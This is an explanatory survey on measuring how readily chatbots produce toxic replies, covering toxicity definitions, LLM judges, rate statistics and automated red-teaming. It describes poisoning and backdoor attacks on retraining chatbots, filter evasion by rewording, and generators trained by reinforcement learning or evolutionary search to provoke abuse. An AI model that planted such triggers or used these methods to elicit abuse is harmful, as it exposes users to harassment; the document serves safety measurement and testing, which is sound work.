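# Measuring How Readily Chatbots Turn Toxic, with Language Models as Testers and Judges

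## Toxic replies, chatbot pipelines and the case for automated measurement

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots today run on a large language model, a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text, some of it abusive, comes from the open internet, and chatbots sometimes insult, threaten or demean their users. A chatbot's vulnerability to toxicity is how often this happens, both with ordinary users and with users who provoke it, and how much that rate changes when a developer or an attacker alters the training data, instructions or filters.

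To measure how readily a chatbot turns toxic, researchers send it a set of messages and calculate the share that draw a toxic reply, called the response toxicity rate. A rate of 3 percent means little unless you know what the messages were and what counted as toxic, and the definition of toxic is less settled than a newcomer might expect.

### What counts as toxic

Courts, platforms and researchers use overlapping but different notions of toxic, hateful, abusive and offensive speech, as Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) point out in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*. The same sentence can be lawful, removable under a platform's rules, and toxic in one dataset but not in another, without any of these judgments being wrong. Studies of chatbots also define toxicity differently. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues,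 2023) counts any language that is harmful to a user. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) defines it more narrowly, as offensive language with hateful or violent content.

If a chatbot tells a user that he is an idiot and that nobody likes him, the reply is toxic under the definition in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the home page of Perspective API, a Google tool that scores comments. That definition covers anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. The reply also fits OpenAI's harassment category, which includes harassing language towards any target. It falls outside the hate category of Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, because that category requires an attack on people for personal characteristics such as race or national origin. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares these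 policies and also covers Google's ShieldGemma, whose hate policy explicitly names racial slurs. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gathers 20 definitions of hate speech and advises against basing any definition on "protected groups", because ideas of which groups qualify vary with culture and law.

Computing a toxicity rate also requires deciding how severe a reply must be to count as toxic. For example, a prompt in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) sets out a scale for chatbot replies from 1 (hate speech, threats and insults) through 3 (clumsy or impolite wording) to 5 (polite and neutral text). Anyone calculating a rate from these grades has to decide whether to count a 3 as toxic.

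Berlin and Swanda (2026) report in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* that small differences in definition can change the share of flagged conversations tenfold. They had one language model apply six definitions per category to the same 392 conversations, and compared the results with each other and with human labels. For non-violent crime, a broad category, any two sets of labels disagreed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000. For hate speech, the range was 3 to 20. This low range probably makes the hate-speech definitions look more consistent than they are, because the test set has no hate-speech category and may have contained few conversations on which the labels could differ.

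Whether a reply is toxic depends as much on the surrounding conversation as on its wording. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, distinguish a chatbot that starts the abuse from one that goes along with a user's abuse, and class dangerous advice in an emergency as a separate problem. A reply such as "I agree with you!" is harmless by itself but toxic as an answer to a hateful remark. Conversely, a reply may contain hateful wording only because it quotes a claim in order to reject it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, ran several detection systems on expert-written rebuttals that did this. GPT-4, the best performer at the time, labeled about 9 percent of the rebuttals hateful, and Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20 percent. Slurs that a community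 has reclaimed cause similar trouble, and Chance and Chang found no system that reliably agreed with members of the communities concerned.

Separating the user's conduct from the chatbot's also helps. Berlin and Swanda label intent and content separately, so a user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent even if the chatbot refuses. A toxicity rate measures the chatbot's replies. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), an audit of 17 lists of safety categories, likewise classifies the hate definitions in Llama Guard and Azure AI Content Safety as applying to output.

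Toxicity has no standard definition, so the practical approach is to use each study's own definition and raters. A reply is toxic if the study's human raters, following its written definition, would call it abusive, hateful, threatening or otherwise harmful to the reader. The label they give, usually by majority, is the human reference label. Two studies with different definitions can therefore report different rates for the same chatbot and both be right.

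### From base model to filter

A chatbot's dialogue pipeline is everything that shapes its replies. It starts with a base model, which has learned general language, mostly from the web. Vulnerability at this stage depends on how much abuse the model has absorbed and could reproduce. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of conversations, each split into a context (the preceding turns) and the reply that followed. Weeks and colleagues built one of their test chatbots this way, using a base model of 140 million parameters, tiny by present standards, and 13,118 conversations from sites for learners of English. A model fine-tuned on hostile replies to friendly remarks learns to give such replies. The same group found that chatbots fine-tuned for traits such as empathy were harder to corrupt, so good examples can also protect a model.

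Some developers keep training a chatbot after release, using its recent conversations with users. Weeks and colleagues study this practice under the name dialog-based learning. The model trains only on the users' turns, to avoid reinforcing its own mistakes. The weakness is that anyone who talks to the chatbot contributes to its next training set.

Instructions are text that the developer places before the conversation to set the chatbot's role and limits. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models as AI companions by giving each one a card with a character's name, relationship to the user and temperament. A model that is polite by default may turn cruel when the card describes a cruel character, so its toxicity rate can differ from role to role. Earlier turns of the conversation that the chatbot can still process affect the reply in much the same way.

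The model uses all this to compute a probability for each possible next word, and a sampling rule picks one. Beam search, which Si and colleagues used in their experiments, keeps to the more likely sequences, while random sampling sometimes produces unlikely ones. An abusive reply that occurs once in 500 tries will not appear in most tests of 100 messages.

Last, a filter may check the drafted reply and replace it with something harmless. Any abuse the filter misses reaches the user. Weeks and colleagues got toxic text past several filters, including Perspective API, with off-the-shelf tools that make small changes to the wording. A toxicity rate describes the whole pipeline on a given date, because a new filter can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

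### Accidental and deliberate toxicity

Some chatbots become toxic by accident, because their training data contains abuse that nobody meant to include. Si and colleagues found that two publicly available chatbots gave toxic replies even to some inoffensive messages, though no attacker had tampered with their training. Computer scientists in a Virginia Tech project set out to learn whether a dataset that is 5 percent toxic produces a chatbot that is 5 percent toxic. There is little reason to expect the two figures to match, because many steps separate the dataset from the finished chatbot.

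Users can also provoke toxicity without changing the model, by insulting the chatbot, baiting it or searching for phrasings that trigger toxic replies. Such input is common. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reports that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. A test that uses only polite messages therefore leaves out a good deal of real use.

Planting toxicity, by contrast, changes the model. In a poisoning attack, someone slips abusive text into the training data, for instance by posing as an ordinary user of a chatbot that retrains on its conversations. Weeks and colleagues automated the whole attack, using language models as the fake users. An indiscriminate attack raises the toxicity rate for messages of every kind. A backdoor attack ties the abuse to a trigger, such as a particular word, and the chatbot behaves normally until a message contains it. Even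 a large test set will show a low toxicity rate for such a chatbot if none of its messages contain the trigger.

Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter in March 2016, within a day of its launch, because of its offensive posts. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames them on a coordinated attack. In South Korea, the start-up Scatter Lab withdrew its chatbot Luda in 2021. According to The Korea Times (2021), Luda had attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks before it began to produce hate speech about minorities, pregnant women and disabled people. Luda had learned from couples' private messages, but users also traded ways to "educate" it with abuse (Daum, *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics*), so it is hard to tell how much of the hate speech was accidental and how much was provoked. In November 2026, Apple removed the companion app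 Talkie, which had 11 million monthly users, over reports of sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*).

### Why people cannot rate every reply

A study that collects 100,000 replies and has five people rate each one, the minimum in the data that Chance and Chang used, needs 500,000 judgments. At an assumed 30 seconds per judgment and $15 an hour, these would take about 4,170 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person, and cost $62,500. That covers one measurement of one pipeline, which has to be repeated at the same cost whenever the developer retrains the model or changes the filter. A language model could judge each reply once for a total of $100, assuming 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per judgment and a price of $1 per million tokens.

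Toxicity studies can require tens of thousands of chatbot replies or more. Weeks and colleagues ran five trials of 2,000 messages for each setting of their indiscriminate attack. Their main results cover two chatbots, three ways of writing the poison and three doses of it, for a total of 180,000 replies. Liao and colleagues ran 52,000 conversations, testing ten models on 1,300 scenarios at four conversation lengths. Human test users are no easier to supply than human raters, and Weeks and colleagues judged using them prohibitively expensive and ethically troubling for experiments on this scale.

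Researchers therefore use language models to write the tests, play the users and judge the replies. In *CompanionSafe*, Claude Opus 5 broke 13 categories of harm into 135 specific behaviors to test for. GPT-4o wrote the user profiles, companion characters and scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged each conversation safe or unsafe. Liao and colleagues drew up the list of user attributes themselves, reviewed all 135 behaviors, and chose Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge because it agreed best with human labels. People still decide what counts as toxic and whether the tests are fair, and their labels on a sample are the main evidence that the judge can be trusted.

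Berlin and Swanda would give models more of the work. They argue that human raters cannot keep a definition of several hundred lines in mind, so a strong model that reads the full text should also supply the reference labels, and people should decide only what each category ought to mean. This may well make the labels more consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong, and the change removes most of the outside check on the model.

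### The two kinds of judge error

A judge can err by passing a toxic reply or flagging a harmless one. The table shows a hypothetical judge's results on 1,000 replies, 50 of which are toxic according to the human reference labels.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not toxic | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of toxic replies that the judge flags (40 of 50, or 80 percent). The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic replies that it flags (38 of 950, or 4 percent). Precision is the share of flagged replies that are toxic (40 of 78, or about 51 percent).

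This judge classifies 952 of 1,000 replies correctly, only two more than a judge that never flagged anything. Nearly half its flags are false alarms, and it puts the toxicity rate at 7.8 percent when the true figure is 5. Harmless replies outnumber toxic ones by 19 to 1, so even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were toxic, the same judge would flag 8 of them along with about 40 harmless ones. Its precision would drop to 17 percent with no change in its recall or false-positive rate.

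GPT-4 had a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of about 9 percent in the test by Gligorić and colleagues, where every harmless text was a rebuttal of hate and so unusually easy to mistake for it. Weeks and colleagues tuned their toxicity classifier for precision because they preferred to understate a chatbot's toxicity rather than exaggerate it. The classifier reached a precision of 95.8 percent at a recall of 65.9 percent. However, they had trained it on Wikipedia comments, and its precision would be lower on a set of chatbot replies with a smaller share of abuse, even if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

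## The response toxicity rate and what it depends on

A chatbot's toxicity rate depends on the messages used to test it, even if the judge makes no errors. A chatbot may almost never insult anyone during small talk but insult one in five users who insult it first. Its rate then depends mostly on the proportion of test users who insult it first.

### Defining the rate

Let x be an input, meaning a message together with any earlier turns that the chatbot sees. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may answer the same input politely once and abusively the next time, so each input has a probability p(x) of drawing a toxic reply. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this kind of quantity an elicitation probability, and one way to estimate it is to sample many replies to the same input. The response toxicity rate R is the average of p(x)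 over a stated distribution of inputs, where D(x) is the share of inputs that are x:

R = Σ D(x) · p(x)

Suppose a chatbot gives toxic replies to 0.1 percent of small talk, 2 percent of messages about politics and 20 percent of insults. If its users send 90 percent small talk, 9 percent politics and 1 percent insults, its response toxicity rate is 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.47 percent. A tester who sends the three kinds in equal numbers would measure a rate of 7.4 percent, about 16 times as high.

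Testers can't try every input, so they send a sample and use the share of toxic replies as an estimate of R. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two estimates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable. They write about attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that an attacker gets a model to fulfill, but the argument also applies to toxicity. A tester has to state what counts as toxic, which distribution the inputs come from, and how the pipeline was set up. The setup includes the developer's instructions, the maximum reply length, and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

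A chatbot could get a lower toxicity rate just because its replies are short. *GLM-130B* (2022), which introduced a large bilingual language model, scored only the first full sentence of each output because Perspective's toxicity score seemed to rise with sentence length.

The tester should also say whether the rate describes only the messages in the test or all messages like them. The US standards agency NIST makes this distinction for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to ExecutiveGov, benchmark accuracy measures performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy estimates it for a broader population of similar ones. The broader estimate is usually more interesting, but it is also more uncertain.

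### Joint and conditional rates

Si and colleagues measured two chatbots in 2022, both tiny and dated by present standards. BlenderBot-small had about 90 million parameters and training on deliberately friendly conversations. TwitterBot had more than 700 million and training on Twitter data. The researchers drew a million messages from 4chan's politics board, /pol/, which is known for its toxicity, and another million from four Reddit forums, keeping only texts of 5 to 20 words. The chatbots saw each message without any earlier conversation. Perspective scored every message and reply from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. This puts each message and its reply into one of four classes. The shares for /pol/ were:

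| Message and reply | BlenderBot-small | TwitterBot |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic message, toxic reply | 3.17% | 4.30% |
| Toxic message, non-toxic reply | 24.98% | 23.87% |
| Non-toxic message, toxic reply | 5.21% | 2.68% |
| Non-toxic message, non-toxic reply | 66.64% | 69.15% |

Adding the two classes with toxic replies gives a toxicity rate of 8.38 percent for BlenderBot-small and 6.98 percent for TwitterBot.

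In the table from Si and colleagues, a non-toxic message drew a toxic reply from BlenderBot-small in 5.21 percent of all pairs. They describe this in the text as a share of the toxic responses, but each column of the table adds up to 100 percent, so it is a share of all pairs. Toxic replies appeared in 8.38 percent of pairs, so about 62 percent of them followed a non-toxic message.

The figures in the table are joint rates, which depend on how common each kind of message is as well as on how the chatbot responds to it. Dividing each joint rate by that kind's share of all messages gives the conditional rate, which is how often a message of that kind drew a toxic reply. This was about 7.3 percent for non-toxic messages (5.21 / 71.85) and about 11.3 percent for toxic ones (3.17 / 28.15). Toxic messages were therefore about one and a half times as likely to draw a toxic reply, but non-toxic messages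 accounted for most of the toxic replies because they were much more common. For TwitterBot, the conditional rates were 3.7 percent for non-toxic messages and 15.3 percent for toxic ones.

The ranking of the two chatbots also depends on the messages they receive. BlenderBot-small had the higher rate on /pol/ because it gave toxic responses to non-toxic messages more often than TwitterBot did. If the conditional rates stayed the same but toxic messages made up more than about 47 percent of the total, TwitterBot would have the higher rate. TwitterBot did have the higher rate on all four Reddit forums, for example 3.55 percent against 2.01 percent on the politics forum.

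Si and colleagues also suggest that milder messages may provoke more toxic replies. They sorted messages into 100 groups by meaning and found that groups with lower toxicity scores tended to draw replies with higher ones. However, the groups contained only non-toxic messages that had drawn a toxic reply, so the pattern is weak evidence about messages in general, and the conditional rates suggest the opposite. All these figures also rely on Perspective to identify toxicity. Three of the researchers labeled a sample of messages and replies, and against their majority vote Perspective had a precision of 53 percent and a recall of 64 percent.

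### Ordinary use, provocation, triggers and the worst case

A developer deciding whether to release a new version needs to know how often ordinary users will receive abusive replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove everything after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this method to forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol will violate the company's harassment policy. Even this low rate would mean 86,000 harassing replies a day if the model wrote a billion replies daily.

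The rate under provocation helps a developer decide what to train against and where to put a filter. OpenAI measures something close to it with prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. On the hard prompts for hate and harassment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe replies 1.8 percent of the time, some 200 times its forecast harassment rate in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent average traffic. Nor can one divide by a constant to get from one rate to the other, as the figures for hate from Williams and colleagues show:

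| Model | Hate in ordinary use, per 100,000 replies | Unsafe replies to hard hate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.4 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38.0 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 produced hate more than three times as often as GPT-5 in ordinary use, but only half as often on the hard prompts. Part of this may come from changes in what users were asking, since the conversations span seven months. In 13 cases across nine categories of disallowed content, the rate in ordinary use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The hard prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of these cases, and the simulation did so in 12. But for hate and harassment, the hard prompts predicted the direction of all six changes, including small ones. They seem to predict fairly well whether toxicity will rise or fall, but not by how much.

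The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, cares little that people can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as such statements are rare in practice. This is reasonable for a private assistant but less convincing for a chatbot that posts in public, as Tay did, because everyone can read what one hostile user provokes it to say.

A third quantity is the conditional rate for messages that contain a particular phrase or topic. A developer needs it to decide whether to retrain the chatbot on a subject or suspect that someone has planted a trigger. The overall rate can hide such a problem. If a phrase occurs in one message in 10,000 and draws a toxic reply half the time, it adds only 5 toxic replies per 100,000 messages.

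Si and colleagues found that the non-toxic messages that drew toxic replies from BlenderBot-small were often about race, gender or politics, and were often phrased as questions. For example, "What did The Simpsons mean by this?" had a toxicity score of 0.058 and drew an antisemitic reply that scored 0.753. But they counted words only in the messages that drew toxic replies, and those messages came from a politics board, where political words are common anyway. Calculating a rate for a topic also requires counting the messages on that topic that drew harmless replies.

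Finally, a search can look for the worst case, the input with the highest p(x). The worst case matters for harms that a developer cannot accept even once, and for judging how much effort an attacker would need. Any search gives only a lower bound, because a better one might find something worse. In the study by Si and colleagues, a separate safety classifier flagged 0.10 percent of a larger chatbot's (BlenderBot-large) replies to polite conversation, 1.00 percent of its replies to offensive messages, 3.07 percent of its replies to messages that people had written as traps, and 9.43 percent of its replies to the most effective messages from ToxicBuddy, the researchers' automatic query generator. Even the last figure is an average over many generated messages, some of which presumably drew toxic replies much more often than others.

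Sampling ordinary traffic is a poor way to find the worst case. OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Jones and colleagues try to forecast behavior too rare to appear in a small test. They estimate p(x) for each test query, take the ten highest values and extend the trend to a much larger set. In tests on requests for dangerous information, they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not test the method on abuse, and the forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the small set.

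### Scores, thresholds and repeated sampling

So far a reply has been either toxic or not. Many studies use severity scores instead, or draw several replies to each message and look at the worst. Suppose a tester sends three messages, draws four replies to each and scores them from 0 to 1:

| Message | Scores of the four replies | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.60 |
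| B | 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.5, four of the twelve replies are toxic, a rate of 33 percent. With a threshold of 0.8, only one is, a rate of 8 percent. The average score, 0.35, is a poor guide to how many replies are toxic, because twelve replies that each scored 0.35 would have the same average and none would be toxic at either threshold. The average of each message's highest score, called expected maximum toxicity, is 0.63. Two of the three messages drew at least one toxic reply at the 0.5 threshold, so the "any toxic reply in four samples" measure is 67 percent.

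*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used the last two measures with 25 samples per prompt, and many later studies adopted them with other settings. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) draws 10 samples at a temperature of 0.7, while *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) draws one at a temperature of 1.0. Both measures rise with the number of samples, as *Aya Model* (2024) points out, so results from studies with different numbers of samples are not comparable.

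The names are also confusing. "Toxicity probability" usually means the chance of at least one toxic reply in k samples, and *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) calls the plain share of toxic replies the "toxic fraction". Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, describe toxicity probability as an average score, but they report 99.5 percent for Mistral 7B on toxic prompts and an expected maximum of only 0.86. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so their figure must measure something else, probably how often the score passed a threshold.

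If an input has probability p of drawing a toxic reply, the chance of at least one toxic reply in k independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1 percent, this is 9.6 percent with 10 samples and 22 percent with 25. The average over many inputs also depends on how p varies between them. For example, a chatbot with a 1 percent chance of giving a toxic reply to each message has the same toxicity rate, 1 percent, as one that always gives a toxic reply to 1 percent of messages and never to the rest. But with 25 samples per message, the first chatbot gives at least one toxic reply to 22 percent of messages, while the second still does so for only 1 percent.

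Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in real models. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 different sampling settings. The single-reply success rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to succeed on a single try, but it gave others a small chance where they had practically none before, and a small chance per try adds up over 49 tries. They also criticize an earlier study that reported 89 percent success for one attack and 31 percent for another, because the first attack had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had one.

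Repeated sampling explains only part of the gap between some published figures. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, each of the five language models had about a 50 percent or greater chance of producing at least one toxic output in 25 samples from a non-toxic prompt. By the formula, 50 percent corresponds to a single-reply rate of at least 2.7 percent, and possibly far more if a few prompts produced most of the toxic outputs. Si and colleagues sent non-toxic prompts from the same collection to three chatbots and collected one reply per prompt. Between 0.03 and 0.23 percent of the replies were toxic. The remaining difference, more than tenfold, must come from other factors, such as the models, their sampling rules, and the use of sentence fragments as messages to a chatbot.

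The single-reply rate suits a user who asks once, but if the user keeps asking for a new answer, the any-in-k measure is a better fit. For persistent attackers, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots results against the number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Readers can then choose the number of attempts that fits their own users.

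## Writing test messages and simulating users automatically

Researchers have several ways to produce test messages without hiring people to write them. The simplest is to reuse messages that people wrote for other purposes, and the most elaborate is to have a language model talk to the chatbot for many turns and adapt to its replies. Methods that are better at drawing toxic replies tend to use messages that are less like ordinary traffic, so their results reflect the chatbot's worst behavior more and its average behavior less.

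### Existing messages and prompted questions

Sampling from a corpus requires only a collection of messages and a rule for choosing among them. Si and colleagues, for example, drew short posts from 4chan and Reddit. The messages are real, and a tester can send the same ones to every chatbot. But 4chan users wrote their posts for each other, and a post taken out of its thread may make little sense as the start of a conversation.

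Other collections contain messages written to provoke unsafe replies. For the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, paid workers wrote such messages while talking with a chatbot. Such a collection leaves out any provocation its writers did not think of. It is also fixed, so a developer can train a chatbot to handle these messages without making it much safer in response to others.

A language model can write new test messages on request. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, both as the basis of the chatbot they tested and to write the questions. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) They collected half a million different questions by having Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone. A classifier flagged 3.7 percent of the chatbot's replies as offensive,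 18,444 in all. Only about 2.3 percent of the questions were offensive, so at least a third of the offensive replies followed inoffensive questions. By comparison, 36 percent of the workers' opening questions in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset were offensive.

Prompting also lets the tester choose the topic by changing a line of the instruction. Perez and colleagues had Gopher list groups of people and write question templates with a gap for the group's name, then compared the chatbot's replies from group to group. The replies were more often offensive about white men than about Sufi Muslims, a difference they attributed to the wording of the chatbot's own instructions. The method needs supervision, since Gopher's list of groups included gnomes and people who like brunch.

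A model's questions reflect its training data, so some topics come up constantly and others almost never. People overlook different topics, which is a good reason to use both model-written and human-written tests. Of the 100 phrases in the generated questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never occurred in the human turns of the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset.

### Generators trained on past successes

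Most prompted questions draw harmless replies, but a tester can use the ones that draw offensive replies to write better questions. Perez and colleagues first did this without training, by adding five earlier questions to the instruction as examples. They picked each question with probability proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. The new questions drew more offensive replies and were about as varied as the earlier ones. Fine-tuning the question-writing model on the successful questions raised the share of offensive replies by a similar amount but made the questions less varied.

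ToxicBuddy, the query generator of Si and colleagues, also learns from past successes. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the non-toxic /pol/ posts that had drawn toxic replies from TwitterBot, so that it would write similar ones. Against TwitterBot, 23.47 percent of the generated messages were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply, compared with 2.68 percent of the original posts. Against BlenderBot-small, the same procedure lowered the figure from 5.21 percent to 2.70 percent.

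The generator trained on TwitterBot's failures also drew toxic replies from three chatbots not used in its training. The table compares its messages with human-written adversarial messages from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset. The Perspective columns give the share of all messages that were non-toxic and drew a toxic reply. The other two columns give the share of all replies that a separate safety classifier labeled unsafe.

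| Chatbot | ToxicBuddy, by Perspective | Human traps, by Perspective | ToxicBuddy, by safety classifier | Human traps, by safety classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-medium | 3.27% | 2.01% | 2.90% | 1.69% |
| BlenderBot-large | 6.67% | 3.50% | 5.80% | 3.07% |
| DialoGPT | 8.27% | 1.69% | 3.70% | 1.27% |

The Perspective columns are a little unfair to the human writers, because they ignore replies to toxic messages and the writers' traps were more toxic on average. But ToxicBuddy also leads in the other columns, by a factor of about two to three. The rates of such old models are mainly of historical interest, but the transfer from one chatbot to another still matters, because it lets an attacker prepare messages without access to the target.

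A trained generator mainly produces variations on messages that have already worked. Si and colleagues sorted the training posts into 100 groups by meaning and kept only the 25 groups that had drawn the most toxic replies. The success rate against TwitterBot rose from 23.47 to 37.67 percent. The messages also became more alike. Their Self-BLEU score, which measures how much their word sequences overlap, rose from 0.41 to 0.52.

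### The feedback loop and its drift toward repetition

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, turns this into a continuous loop. The generator writes a message, the chatbot replies, and a detector scores the reply for toxicity. Training then makes the generator more likely to write messages like those that drew high-scoring replies. After thousands of rounds, the generator should draw toxic replies far more often than at the start.

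The generator also tends to repeat itself. Suppose three kinds of question draw toxic replies 40, 35 and 30 percent of the time. A generator that produces all three equally often succeeds 35 percent of the time, while one that produces only the first kind succeeds 40 percent. The reward therefore favors dropping the other two, although a developer would want to know about all three. Even if all three were equally effective, finding the others would not increase the reward once the generator had found the first.

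Perez and colleagues tried to prevent this with a penalty for moving too far from the generator's starting point. With the weakest penalty, more than 40 percent of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78 percent of all the questions contained the word "invisible". They were mostly versions of one question, which asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A figure like 40 percent therefore mostly reflects the chatbot's answer to that question, and a developer could cut it sharply by fixing that answer alone. With the strongest penalty they tried, the questions were about as varied and effective as those of the paid human writers.

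A penalty of this kind discourages change in general, including useful change. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, instead paid the generator for novelty. In simplified form, the quantity it maximizes is:

toxicity of the reply − β · (distance from the starting model) + λ₁ · (randomness) + λ₂ · (new wording) + λ₃ · (new meaning)

The weights β and λ set how much each term counts. The wording term falls as a message shares more word sequences with earlier messages, and the meaning term falls as its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, gets closer to those of earlier messages. Both terms compare the message with everything the generator has written during training, so the reward for a successful message shrinks each time the generator repeats it. Randomness alone left the variety of wording unchanged, and sampling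 at a higher temperature also fell well short of the novelty rewards.

Hong and colleagues used a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the generator. It drew more toxic replies from two chatbots trained to follow instructions than earlier methods did, and its successful messages were more varied. The researchers suggest that exploring more widely helped it find messages the other methods missed. It also found 196 messages that drew replies classified as toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta had reported gave no toxic replies to a standard set of prompts. Those 196 messages are the successes from a long search, so they don't show how often the model gives toxic replies.

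Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, reward diversity differently, based on how far apart the prompts in a batch are in the tested model's embeddings. This discourages repetition within a batch, but a generator could still repeat prompts from one batch to the next.

Hong and colleagues measured diversity only among messages whose replies exceeded a given toxicity threshold, because a generator could otherwise get an excellent score by writing varied messages that provoke no toxic replies. Even with this filter, Self-BLEU treats a paraphrase as new because the words differ. Embeddings catch many paraphrases, but neither measure can detect a topic that users raise and the generator never tried.

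### Evolutionary search

A search can also improve a message without training a generator. EvoTox, the system in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025), starts from a question in HarmfulQA, a collection of about 1,900 questions on harmful subjects. A second language model rewrites the question in five ways, each meant to draw a different kind of answer: racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or generally toxic. The tested chatbot answers all five, and Perspective scores each answer on six categories, such as insult and threat, with the highest becoming the answer's score. The rewrite with the highest-scoring answer replaces the current question for the next round, unless the current question's answer scored higher. A run lasts ten rounds, or 50 tests.

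Corbo and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. They used an uncensored version of Vicuna only to write questions, which it did better than the ordinary version. They compared EvoTox with random questions from HarmfulQA, two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and MaliciousInstructions) and a set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They ran each method 100 times. The effect size in the table is the probability that a random EvoTox run scored higher than a random result from the other method, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no difference. The ranges cover four versions of EvoTox and different question writers.

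| Tested chatbot | Against random questions | Against the two request sets | Against jailbreaks | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.99–1.00 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.88–0.92 | 22% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.85–0.91 | 35% |

The extra time is modest because the chatbot's answers take up most of a test. They typically take about 10 seconds, while Perspective takes a tenth of a second.

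These effect sizes show how consistently EvoTox scored higher, but not by how much. In Corbo and colleagues' preliminary experiments, scores leveled off at about 0.35 on average, which is not high on a scale from 0 to 1. Some jailbreaks reached higher peaks than EvoTox, although their average was lower. The comparison also favors EvoTox because it is the only method that selects for Perspective scores, and because many of the competing prompts ask for dangerous instructions, which a chatbot can give in polite language that Perspective would score as harmless.

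EvoTox starts each run from a new question, so it cannot settle on one question across runs. But within a run it keeps only one question at a time and may get stuck on a mediocre one. One variant halves any score above 0.35 to push the search toward other questions. It often reached higher peak scores but did about the same on average. Another variant, which shows the question-writing model its recent attempts, did clearly worse, perhaps because the model handled the longer instructions poorly.

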